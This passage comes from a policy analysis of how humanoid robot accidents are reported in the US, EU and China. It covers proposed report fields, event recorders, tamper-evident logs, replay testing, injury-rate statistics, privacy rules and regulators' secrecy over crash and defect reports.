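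An employer can report an accident on time and still leave out the information investigators most need. In the Chinese factory, the accident report has no required field for the software version, so county officials might never learn that the robot had installed an update the night before. American records have similar omissions. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* gives an official account of an accident at 9:15 a.m. on 5 February 2019. An employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine, closed its interlocked door and was injured by the robotic arm. The summary does not include the robot's maker, model or software version.

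When a robot hurts someone in a private home, the maker may have data from the incident without knowing that anyone was hurt. Its server might have recorded a sudden load on the robot's shoulder, but not that a guest was on the floor. The guest doesn't have to tell anyone, and the family may not have noticed that the robot had been updated. Under American law, a company is expected to investigate, but only once something prompts it to.

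Among bystanders, pedestrians are worst off because they may not know who made or operated the robot, and it may have left before anyone asks. A factory worker has an employer who must report severe injuries, and a guest in a home can ask the family what robot it owns. The European accident notice covers anyone injured, whether or not they are a customer, but it applies only if the injury is serious and the maker knows about it.

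Faulty updates are hard to detect from individual accidents because they change every robot at once. Suppose an update makes a robot swing its arm dangerously once in 10,000 hours of work, and 5,000 robots each work eight hours a day. The fleet would produce about four dangerous swings a day, but an owner with one robot would wait almost three and a half years, on average, to see one. If a swing hurt someone in each of the six settings on the same morning, no operator would have reason to suspect the update.

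Ingold argues that the CPSC's rules are intended for products that stay largely the same after they leave the factory. The commission has acknowledged in its own reporting that products which learn from their users can develop hazards that tests before sale would not predict. Makers' duty to report hazards to the CPSC covers a bad update. But neither the CPSC nor the European and Chinese authorities in the table require a maker to report that it has changed how 5,000 robots move, unless it has reason to think the change is dangerous.

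Finally, apart from any medical-device trend report, none of the reports in the table has to state how many hours the robots worked, so an authority might mistake extra reports from a growing fleet for a sign of a second fault. European factory statistics would not prevent this mistake. European Union guidance on machinery data lists codes for "material agents", the objects involved in accidents at work, and different machines might appear under these codes. The codes can help to group accidents by type of machine, but not to calculate a rate.

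### Do existing duties already cover humanoids?

One could object that authorities need to know about dangerous models, not every bruise. An update that makes every robot swing its arm is a defect, and makers in all three jurisdictions must already report dangerous products of any kind. The first row of the table supports this view. A special rule for humanoids might only make companies report the same facts twice.

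Duplicate rules are expensive for manufacturers. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the decision to take machinery out of the main part of the AI Act, which the trade association estimates will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. Perlo, Robey and colleagues, in *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, find existing American, European and British policies insufficient for robots that learn and act with more autonomy. But they also call the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law confusing, and warn that new rules written without regard to existing ones could make robots less safe.

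DIGITALEUROPE's estimate is weak evidence against accident reporting, though, because it describes the duplicated work of proving before sale that a machine meets two sets of rules. Reporting an accident should cost far less, judging by the two hours that NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, estimates for a crash report.

Cars are a better test of whether defect notices are enough. American carmakers already had to report safety defects when NHTSA ordered crash reports in 2021. The crash reports were still useful because they let the agency compare the robotaxi developer Avride's crashes for itself. Avride would have sent a defect notice only after making that comparison and accepting the result. Philips's long delay over its breathing machines shows the risk of relying on manufacturers to do this.

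The argument that existing law is enough is strongest in the European Union. The EU wrote its Machinery Regulation with some of these robots in mind, since the introductory text mentions machines that learn new actions, become more autonomous and may work in unstructured environments. Makers must report dangerous models in all six settings, and must also report serious accidents involving models that consumers are likely to use. Requiring a second report of the same death in a family's home would therefore add little.

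European reporting rules still have gaps for near misses and for serious accidents with humanoids that only businesses buy. New AI requirements in machinery law might fill the second gap by August 2028. The European Union set that deadline to avoid "a legal gap", and EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the duties, not removing them. But Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that AI performs a growing number of safety-critical functions in machines, and that workers need to know that someone can trace and investigate failures. It is too early to call a further reporting duty redundant until the Commission has written the requirements.

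Lawmakers can also avoid double reporting while still requiring reports. Medical devices remain under both the AI Act and their own regulation, which DIGITALEUROPE regards as a missed opportunity. But for AI in medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so a maker would not have to report an injury such as a broken hip under both laws.

In the United States, a maker that discovers a bad update must already tell the CPSC if families buy the model, so another defect notice would be redundant. If only warehouses and factories buy it, the maker doesn't have to report the update. Employers would report the worst injuries to OSHA, but they may know nothing about the update.

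China's defect-reporting duty is the broadest of the three, so a similarly worded new duty would add almost nothing for household robots. Compliance seems to be the larger problem, since the fines are small and most recalls follow official investigations. The existing duty does not cover robots that only factories buy, and for those robots county officials depend on what employers tell them.

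## What should a humanoid malfunction report contain?

A good report lets an investigator work out what the robot did, why it did it and whether other robots might do the same. Most current general accident rules don't require a report to state the software version or who was controlling the robot.

Air-accident investigators try to establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to robots. A humanoid malfunction report needs at least the twelve fields below. The entries describe an invented accident in which a shop robot walks into a glass table and falls on a customer. The company, robot and figures are also invented.

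| Field | Question | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which robot was it? | Example Robotics, model G2, serial number 00417 |
| Versions | Which other robots might do the same? | Hardware C, firmware 3.8, walking model W17, vision model V42, settings file 9 |
| Last update | Had anything just changed? | V42 replaced V41 at 02:10 that morning |
| Task and instruction | What was the robot meant to do? | Scheduled task: walk to the entrance and greet visitors |
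| Control | Who or what chose the movement? | Software; the attendant had sent no command for 10 minutes |
| Joint positions, speeds and forces | Did the body do what the software commanded? | Walking at 0.8 m/s; joints within 1° of their commands until contact, then a sharp rise in force at the left knee |
| Perception | What did the software detect? | A clear path for 2 m, though the camera image shows a glass table 0.6 m ahead |
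| Stop commands | Did anyone try to stop it, and what happened? | Attendant pressed stop 0.5 s after contact; legs lost power at 0.7 s, during a recovery step |
| Fall or contact | What hit what? | Left shin hit the table at 10:42:07; robot landed on a customer's foot 1.3 s later |
| Setting and people | Who was nearby, and in what conditions? | Dry tiles, no barrier, three customers within 2 m |
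| Injury | Who was hurt, and how badly? | One adult, two broken bones in the foot, no hospital admission |
| Repair | What has changed since? | New ankle motor; V41 restored the same afternoon |

The joint data should include both commanded and actual positions. If the joints followed their commands, the cause is probably in the software or the instructions. If they didn't, a motor may have failed or someone may have pushed the robot. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a study of robot navigation models, applies the same idea to camera movement. Its recordings contain the command and the disturbance at every step, so the researchers can separate the movement the software commanded from the rest.

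The invented report includes a settings file because the learned model's version number is not enough to identify the software. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) traced failures in simulated tasks to the settings that translate a model's output into physical movement, even though the model was unchanged.

The stop field needs separate times for the button press, the robot's response and the end of the movement. In the Linyi case, those three times would have confirmed or refuted the rental company's explanation. In the invented case, they raise the possibility that the robot would have regained its balance if the attendant had not pressed stop.

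Repairs can destroy evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends protecting people first, then preserving evidence, then correcting the fault. The shop was right to restore V41, but engineers could test V42 afterwards only if someone had kept a copy with its settings.

A complete report will usually need information from both the attendant, who saw the accident, and the maker, who knows the software.

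### What two existing templates leave out

Two templates from 2025 cover AI incidents in general. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, deal mainly with software agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web or writing code with little supervision. They look for causes in how the developer built the system, in the context where it ran and in the agent's handling of the task, such as overlooking an input. To find these causes, an investigator needs:

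- activity logs, which cover instructions, inputs, outputs and any reasoning that the model wrote out before acting
- system documentation, including the exact version, the run settings and a log of changes
- information about the tools the agent used, such as their versions, permissions and errors

They recommend including the version, basic tool information and any non-sensitive or redacted parts of the logs in the report itself. The developer would keep the complete logs for a set period and give them to investigators on request. This would suit humanoids, whose full recordings are too large and too private to attach to a form.

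In the shop accident, these records would include the instruction, the update and V42's mistaken output, but not necessarily the force on the shin, the customer's position or whether the knee motor followed its command. Treating the robot's legs as a "tool" and logging their errors would still miss some falls, because a robot can fall without any part reporting an error. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list may miss causes specific to one field.

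*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's template, which anyone can use to report an incident involving any AI system. The template has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI's connection with the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

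The framework makes the date, the country, the maker, and the system's name and version optional, so a parent could file a valid report about "a dancing robot" that nobody could match to a model. This is reasonable for a public form, since a parent may not know the model, but far too lenient for manufacturers. Authorities can make more criteria mandatory under the framework.

The OECD template covers near misses, which it calls hazards, and has a field for steps to reproduce the incident. But it has no fields for movement, force or stop commands. Its autonomy field can also mislead, because it records the system's maximum level of autonomy. If an attendant steered a robot into a child, the report could still list the robot as highly autonomous because it can walk by itself.

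### How an event recorder works

Most of the technical fields depend on data from the seconds before the accident, when nobody knew that it was coming. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a robot equivalent of the flight recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They chose the word "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to deploy a robot without one. A recorder for a humanoid could work like this:

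1. It continuously writes sensor readings, commands and software decisions to a fixed amount of memory. When the memory is full, new data overwrites the oldest.
2. A trigger, such as a sudden tilt, an unexpected force or a stop command, marks the moment of the event.
3. The recorder continues for a set time to capture what the robot did next, then freezes the whole period in protected memory.
4. It resumes overwriting in a separate area, so a second fall cannot erase the first.

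A robot that brushes against a toddler may not register enough force to set off the trigger, so attendants and householders need a way to freeze the data themselves.

Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A humanoid needs detailed data from just before a fall, but the cause may have occurred much earlier. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that an error can begin when a robot misinterprets its task and become apparent only much later, when the robot touches something.

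A fictional case that Winfield and colleagues worked through in 2020 also shows the value of a long record. An elderly woman falls off a chair at home, and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. The last 24 hours of data show that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's sensors and that its own sensors were giving faulty readings. The cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had probably damaged it. No recorder would have logged the wiping, so the investigators learn of it only by interviewing her.

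Storage should not be a serious obstacle. Suppose a humanoid has 30 joints and records four values for each, 1,000 times a second, using four bytes per value. That comes to about 1.7 gigabytes an hour. Compressed video from one camera, at 5 megabits a second, adds about 2.3 gigabytes an hour. A full day of both would fit on a 128-gigabyte memory card.

The most detailed public design, a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), is much less demanding. It has fields for commanded and actual joint positions, touch, camera images, user commands, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. The suggested default is to record motor data every 2 seconds and images every 10 seconds. In the invented accident, the robot fell from the table to the floor in 1.3 seconds, so the whole fall could happen between two motor records.

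The draft Ethical Black Box standard makes almost all of these operational fields optional and has no trigger to protect the data from being overwritten. If staff stood the robot up and put it back to work, the recorder would eventually overwrite the data from the accident. The draft is a reasonable starting point for slower machines. The project behind it had tested recorders on two small robots, the e-puck and the MiRo, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

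Humanoid engineers already want more detailed logs for their own work. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recordings of sensor data, the controller's variables and the robot's configuration over time, ideally without losing detail, and for software that can replay the run in 3D. A maker that keeps such logs for debugging would have little extra to record for investigators.

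IEEE's transparency standard, IEEE 7001, grades how much an investigator can find out. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft version, which has these levels for robots:

| Level | What an accident investigator gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording that can play back the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
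| 3 | The same log in a recognised format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools for viewing the log |

Under the draft, a robot complied if it reached level 1 for any one of five groups of people. For users, level 1 required a manual, so a humanoid with a manual and no recorder could comply. A regulator that relied on the standard would have to specify which level robots must reach for investigators. It would also have to specify sampling rates and recording times, because the draft described the recorder only in general terms.

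### Protecting the record

A company that may have to pay for an injury has a reason to edit the log. The 2022 draft gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The checksum reveals accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who edits the record can calculate a new one.

Cryptography offers better protection. Each record can include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing one entry breaks every later link. If the robot sends the last fingerprint to an outside body when it freezes the data, nobody can rewrite the file afterwards without being detected. These fingerprints do not prove that the sensors were accurate or that the software recorded everything.

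*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that people trust flight recorders because the airline doesn't build them, seal them or control who opens them. It compares an AI operator's own logs to a logbook kept by the crew. A humanoid's recorder would be less reassuring than an aircraft's, because the robot's maker would probably seal it and may also have caused the accident. A security chip from another supplier could at least confirm which software wrote the log.

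A specification from August 2026 would separate the monitor from the robot altogether. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) sets eleven requirements for an "Independent Conformance Monitor", each with a test that a third party can carry out. It also derives three limits:

- The monitor responds too slowly to take part in controlling the robot, so it can provide evidence of a fall but not prevent one.
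- Averaging cannot make up for poor calibration. If a force sensor reads 5% low, the average of a thousand readings will be 5% low too.
- If the monitor sets its baseline while the robot is still starting up, one of its checks can silently stop working.

The last problem is the most dangerous for an investigation, because the log would look normal and the robot would seem not to be at fault. The specification includes no empirical tests, so it is not yet clear how well the monitor would work on a real fleet.

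Another proposal, *AUDITA* (2026), presents itself as a successor to the ethical black box. It would use one certified record both to learn from an accident and to decide who was liable. That seems workable for data from the robot's joints, which is the same whoever reads it. It is riskier for an attendant's account, because an attendant who expects to be blamed may leave things out. Air-accident investigators generally keep the two purposes separate for this reason.

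### What replaying the log can show

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show why a learned controller failed. The controller's output depends on a huge number of values that were adjusted together in training, and a failure usually doesn't come from any single one.

The most useful test is to give the logged inputs to a copy of the same model. In the shop accident, engineers could feed V42 the last few seconds of camera images. If it classified the path as clear again, they could largely rule out a loose cable or a delayed message. They could then give V41 the same images, and if it detected the table, the update would be the likely cause. They could also edit the images, for example by removing a reflection from the glass, to find out what caused the error.

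For an exact replay, the recorder must save the model's internal state as well as images. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes a system for testing robots, treats an action as the product of both that state and the current observation. Some models also choose partly at random, so *Retriever* (2026) logs the random values or the seeds that produce them. If part of the robot's software runs on another company's server, the log must also contain the server's answers, because the same request could produce a different answer later.

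The maker also has to keep every version it releases and let investigators use it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that investigators without full access often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation.

Repeating the robot's movements in a simulator is much less reliable than repeating the model's inputs. *DexArena* (2026) restored the starting positions of 4,112 accepted demonstrations of simulated hand tasks and repeated the recorded actions in the same version of the simulator, but only 78% succeeded. The rate was 98% for opening and closing things and 38% for scooping up a tomato. Success rates tended to be lower for tasks with more contact. A fall against a table and a person involves a lot of contact, so failing to reproduce it in a simulator would not show that the log was wrong.

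Small differences can also grow as the model responds to new images. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a simulated task in which the researchers changed only the type of processor. The simulator's state differed slightly between processors, starting at the first step. This difference first affected the images at step 54, the robot's actions at step 58 and the outcome at step 88.

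A replay also cannot show whether the shop robot would have stayed upright without the stop command. The legs had no power after 0.7 seconds, so the log contains no data on how the recovery step would have ended. Engineers could simulate the step a thousand times with slightly different starting conditions and count the falls, but the result would be an estimate that depended on how accurately they had modelled the floor, the table and the robot.

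### From reports to a rate

Suppose the invented maker's whole fleet fell six times with V41 and six times with V42, but had used V42 for much less time:

| Invented fleet data | V41 | V42 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 6 | 6 |
| Hours of walking | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Falls per 1,000 hours | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.04 to 0.22 | 0.22 to 1.31 |

The counts are equal, but the rate is six times as high with V42. If the update had made no difference, the chance of six or more of the twelve falls happening in the 10,000 hours with V42 would be about 0.4%. The maker should therefore suspect the update, although a move to busier shops at the same time could also explain the increase.

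The hours used to calculate a rate should match the risk, so falls should be counted per hour of walking and collisions per hour spent within reach of people. If a maker included the hours its robots spent charging overnight, the rate would look better without anyone being safer.

A fleet with no recorded injuries does not have an injury rate of zero. Suppose injuries happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of none in n hours is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

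e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 hours without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. To lower that upper limit to one per million hours, a maker would need three million hours without an injury. At eight hours a day per robot, that would take a fleet of 100 robots more than ten years and a fleet of 5,000 robots 75 days.

The bound also assumes that someone reports every injury. If people report only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. An update that changes how the robot moves should restart the count, because hours with the old controller are weak evidence about the new one.

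### Video and audio from homes

A household robot's event recorder could capture children, visitors, medical equipment and private arguments. Privacy law restricts such recordings in all three jurisdictions, but none bans event recorders outright.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. A short recording that the robot constantly overwrites fits these rules well. The exemption for purely personal use covers a householder but not a maker that collects the footage. A legal duty to report accidents would give the maker a lawful basis for processing the data the duty required, but not for storing every day's video in case it became useful. Details of an injury are health data, which companies may process only under stricter conditions.

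China's Personal Information Protection Law sets similar limits on collection and storage. It treats health data, biometric data and all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. It also allows cameras in public places only as public security requires, which could be a problem for a robot in a shop, though less so for one in a home. A company needs official approval before it gives personal information stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body, which could delay a Chinese maker's response to an investigation abroad.

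The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses, so the rules depend heavily on the state. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects scans of face geometry or voiceprints. Audio is particularly risky because California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation, while federal law generally requires only one participant's. If a robot records two guests talking while its owner is in another room, it is possible that neither guest has consented.

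These rules suggest treating each kind of data differently:

| Data | Before an event | After an event |
|---|---|---|
| Joint data, forces and software versions | Overwrite after about a day | Keep and include in the report |
| Video | Keep on the robot and overwrite within an hour or so | Seal the original; blur faces and private details in the report's copy |
| Audio | Save only commands to the robot, as text with times | Keep the commands; delete any other conversation |
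| Face scans and voiceprints | Leave out of the recorder | Delete any captured by mistake |

Blurring can hide where a child's head or hand was. Software could instead replace each person with a plain outline that keeps their position and posture. Engineers would still need the original images for a replay, since a vision model may respond differently to a blurred face. The maker should therefore preserve an encrypted original for investigators.

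Regular uploads are a poor substitute for a local recorder. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a Unitree G1 sent data about its condition and surroundings to servers in China every 300 seconds without its user's knowledge. Investigators would learn very little about a fall that took 1.3 seconds from readings five minutes apart.

The maker can delete the sealed footage once the investigation and any legal claims are over. A fixed 30-day limit would be too short. In Xiangyang, the injured girl's family was still asking for the robot's log nine months after the kick.

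## Who may see the reports, and what does the industry learn from them?

Other makers can learn from a malfunction report only if they can read it or are told what it contains. American law keeps most company reports about dangerous consumer products secret but makes most vehicle crash reports and medical-device reports public, including the maker's name. The EU and China publish warnings and recalls but little of the evidence behind them.

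### Section 6(b), step by step

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) may tell the public about a company's products. It applies when the public could readily work out which manufacturer the information concerns, even if the commission leaves out the name. U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the procedure:

1. At least 15 days before publishing, the commission sends the manufacturer a summary and gives it a reasonable chance to comment.
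2. The commission takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act.
3. If the manufacturer says a document is inaccurate and the commission disagrees, the commission must normally give at least 5 more days' notice.
4. The manufacturer can use that time to ask a federal court to block publication, which the court may do if the commission skipped the second step. If the commission asks for a fast decision, the court has 30 days.
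5. If the commission publishes something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product or company, it must retract it in an equivalent manner.

Reports that companies file under section 15(b), the duty to report dangerous products, have stronger protection. Even if a report is accurate, the commission may not publish it unless one of these conditions is met:

- The commission has issued a formal complaint that the product is a substantial hazard.
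- It has accepted a written settlement that remedies the problem.
- The company that filed the report agrees.
- The commission publishes a finding that public health and safety requires faster disclosure.

If a maker told the commission that an update made its robots fall, rival makers would normally hear about it only when a recall was announced.

These limits do not apply if the commission goes to court over an imminent hazard or has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule. The second exception is of little use for full-size humanoids because no mandatory standard seems to cover them.

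The most useful exception for the public is SaferProducts.gov, a searchable database that the commission has run since 2011. Consumers, doctors and public officials can use it to report injuries or risks of injury. The commission normally has five working days to send a report to the manufacturer and publishes it ten working days later, along with any comments from the manufacturer. Section 6(b) does not apply to these reports, and the commission does not guarantee their accuracy. A parent could therefore warn other families about a robot within about three weeks, while the manufacturer's own report on the same fault, based on better information, stayed secret.

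The commission could also publish lessons without identifying anyone. Its procedural rule, CPSC's *General background*, describes the restrictions as covering information that readily identifies a manufacturer, so a general warning about robots falling after software updates might be allowed. But so few companies sell humanoids to American households that any useful detail could reveal which one was involved.

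The Act requires the commission to tell manufacturers, where practicable, about significant risks associated with their own products, but it does not clearly require the commission to warn another manufacturer that uses the same faulty component.

### What parents did not know about the Rock 'n Play

Mattel's Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, for about ten years, and families bought 4.7 million of them, according to CBS News' *Fisher-Price "ignored critical warnings" about infant sleeper*. The House Oversight Committee's staff report *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) followed media reports that inclined sleepers conflicted with longstanding guidelines on safe infant sleep.

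Both the company and the commission knew of injuries and deaths by 2012, but the commission did not raise a concern with the company until 2018, according to RTTNews' *Fisher-Price Ignored Safety Warnings On Rock 'n Play Sleeper*. Mattel employees admitted to the committee that the company had known about the deaths. Maloney told the committee's hearing that the company had maintained that its product was not the problem (*Chairwoman Maloney Opening Statement*).

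Parents learned about the deaths partly because, in 2019, the commission mistakenly sent data identifying manufacturers to the magazine Consumer Reports. On 5 April, after the magazine had asked about the data, the commission and Fisher-Price warned parents about ten deaths. The magazine reported 32 deaths three days later, and Fisher-Price recalled the sleeper on 12 April. Two weeks later, a rival, Kids II, recalled its own inclined sleepers.

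Section 6(b) explains only part of the delay. The commission did not need anyone's permission to start asking questions in 2012, and it could have published a safety finding at any time. But secrecy kept parents, paediatricians and rival makers from pressing for action. The product was off the market within days of the disclosure.

Secrecy may also have kept information from the commission itself. CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock ‘n Play* (2023) put the total at over 90 deaths, eight of them after the recall. The public total was a little over 30 when the sleeper was recalled, so the commission seems to have learned of about 50 earlier deaths only after the recall. Presumably, some parents did not connect a death with the sleeper until they read about the others.

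The commission moved faster in 2021 over a Peloton treadmill that could pull children under it. Peloton disclosed a child's death on 18 March. On 17 April the commission used the public-safety exception to publish a warning that Peloton called inaccurate and misleading. Peloton recalled the treadmill on 5 May, and its chief executive apologised for having resisted the recall.

### Does secrecy make companies more honest?

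Defenders of section 6(b) argue that it prevents false alarms, because the public gets reasonably accurate information, and encourages companies to report, because they worry less that a report will unfairly damage their reputation. The law firm Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020) makes both points. The consumer group Public Citizen disagrees. Its *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) argues that big companies use the procedure to delay the release of safety information rather than to correct mistakes.

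The worry about false alarms is reasonable for humanoids. A maker may have to report within 24 hours, before it knows whether a fall came from an update, a worn motor or a child pulling on the robot's arm. If the commission published every first report immediately, some of those reports would be wrong.

The argument that secrecy encourages honest reporting is harder to test because nobody can count the reports that companies decided not to file. Vehicle and medical-device makers send regulators thousands of reports that they know will become public, but most of those reports have clearer triggers, such as a crash or an injury. A consumer-product company has to judge whether its own product is dangerous, and fear of publicity can more easily influence that judgment. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for defect notices than for reports of single events.

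### Trade secrets in crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) updates its public crash files every month. Companies may ask it to withhold three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative (Consumer Reports, 2026).

Tesla withholds all three in nearly all its driver-assistance reports. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* finds that Tesla has withheld 99.9% of the narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Because Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, the public cannot read what happened in most of these crashes.

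Tesla argues that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. The Washington Post sued for the records. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge mostly sided with Tesla and NHTSA. The judge held that the narratives and version data were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the field on operating conditions would cause harm.

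The claim of competitive harm has some basis. Although a version number reveals little about how software works, a rival could count the crashes under each version and estimate how quickly Tesla was improving. But customers and safety researchers would want to make the same comparison.

Tesla was the only operator of fully automated cars to withhold every narrative from its crash reports, until it released all 17 for its robotaxis in spring 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, several involved another driver hitting a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote operator had taken over; one car hit a metal fence at 8 mph and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Before the release, outsiders could not tell whether a crash was caused by a software error, a remote operator or another driver. Withholding the narrative from a humanoid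 report would likewise hide whether a teleoperator had moved the robot. Secrecy probably also hurt Tesla, since many of the crashes were not its fault.

Journalists have tried to identify fatal crashes involving driver assistance by matching the time, place and vehicle in Tesla's reports with local news. Electrek had confirmed nine by 15 October 2026. One killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, and every news outlet had described the other vehicle only as a sedan. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November. A match shows that driver assistance was on at or shortly before the impact, but not that it caused the crash.

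Two of the nine crashes were nearly identical. In Florida, and a few weeks later in Arizona, another vehicle rear-ended a Tesla that was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance on. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. Without the narratives or software versions, outsiders cannot tell whether the same fault stopped both cars.

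In June 2026 two senators asked NHTSA why it lets companies withhold information as confidential. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) points out that the agency's chief counsel decides whether a claim of confidentiality is valid. A few weeks earlier, NHTSA had explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it cannot release confidential business information even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing what companies withhold. Little seems to have changed since. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 questions from NHTSA about its new Cybercab contained no information.

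Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. A robot's fall in a shopping centre is similar, because dozens of people may have seen it.

### Device reports, public and hidden

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more open. Reports in its MAUDE database identify the manufacturer and the device, and usually include a narrative. The agency removes patients' identities and trade secrets from the narrative, but a company designing a surgical robot can still read how its competitors' instruments broke.

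For about two decades, however, the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries that it kept out of MAUDE, its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of this in March 2019. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports. A partly hidden database can mislead people more than a fully secret one, because its users think they have seen all the reports. The FDA ended the programme and released the old records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents.

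### Secrecy and disclosure in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep confidential any information they obtain in applying it. It protects trade secrets, source code, inspections and investigations, though authorities may still issue warnings. Because the 2026 amendment exempted most humanoids from the Act's incident-reporting duty, Article 78 will rarely apply to their accident reports. But the Machinery Regulation has its own confidentiality rule with a similar effect.

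The European Commission publishes alerts about dangerous consumer products on a public website, Safety Gate. Each alert normally includes a photograph, the brand and model, the risk, and what the authorities or the company did about it. Safety Gate does not publish the accident notices that manufacturers file. If a humanoid model seriously injured five people in five countries, the authorities could receive five notices, but the public might see nothing unless an authority acted against the model. Even then, the alert might give no more detail than that the robot could fall over, which would not help another manufacturer find a similar bug.

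The revised Product Liability Directive lets courts order a robot's maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's log, once someone injured by the robot has presented enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the documents. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, as Osborne Clarke explains.

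If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

This gives makers a reason to install event recorders. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* notes that missing evidence about how a machine behaved now has consequences under EU law. A maker with a good log could prove, for example, that an attendant had steered its robot into a child.

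However, a court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence that the defendant has. A maker that never recorded the fall would not be refusing to disclose anything, so the claimant would have to rely on one of the other presumptions. The directive covers manufacturers, importers and some other suppliers, but not a contractor that only operates a robot. In a case like the kick at the Xiangyang museum, the family could use the directive against the maker but would need ordinary national law to get records from the contractor.

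Information disclosed to a claimant also does not automatically reach the rest of the industry. EU member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts in these cases, but a maker can settle long before such a judgment.

### China's public recalls and private files

China's market regulator publishes recall notices, which usually give the model, the number of units, the defect and the remedy. Rival makers can learn from them, but only after the regulator or the company has concluded that there is a defect.

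Accident records are less accessible. Chinese law requires the authorities to publish investigation reports on workplace accidents, except for material that must stay secret. For ordinary accidents, which would include nearly all those involving humanoids, any published report is likely to be on a local government's website. Files such as witness statements and robot logs are generally not released. If there was no formal investigation, there may be nothing to publish. In the Xiangyang case, local authorities told reporters their conclusion but did not release the log.

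China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, makes it harder for investigators abroad to get evidence. Under Article 36, companies and individuals in China may not give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. The rule covers both personal data, such as a video of a child, and technical data, such as a log of joint positions. Fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases.

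Suppose a Chinese-made humanoid breaks a woman's hip in Munich, and a German court orders the maker to hand over a log stored in Shenzhen. If the Chinese authorities refuse to approve the transfer or take too long, the maker must either break Chinese law or risk having the German court presume its robot was defective. An American court could put the maker in a similar position, since American judges can order disclosure even when foreign law forbids it.

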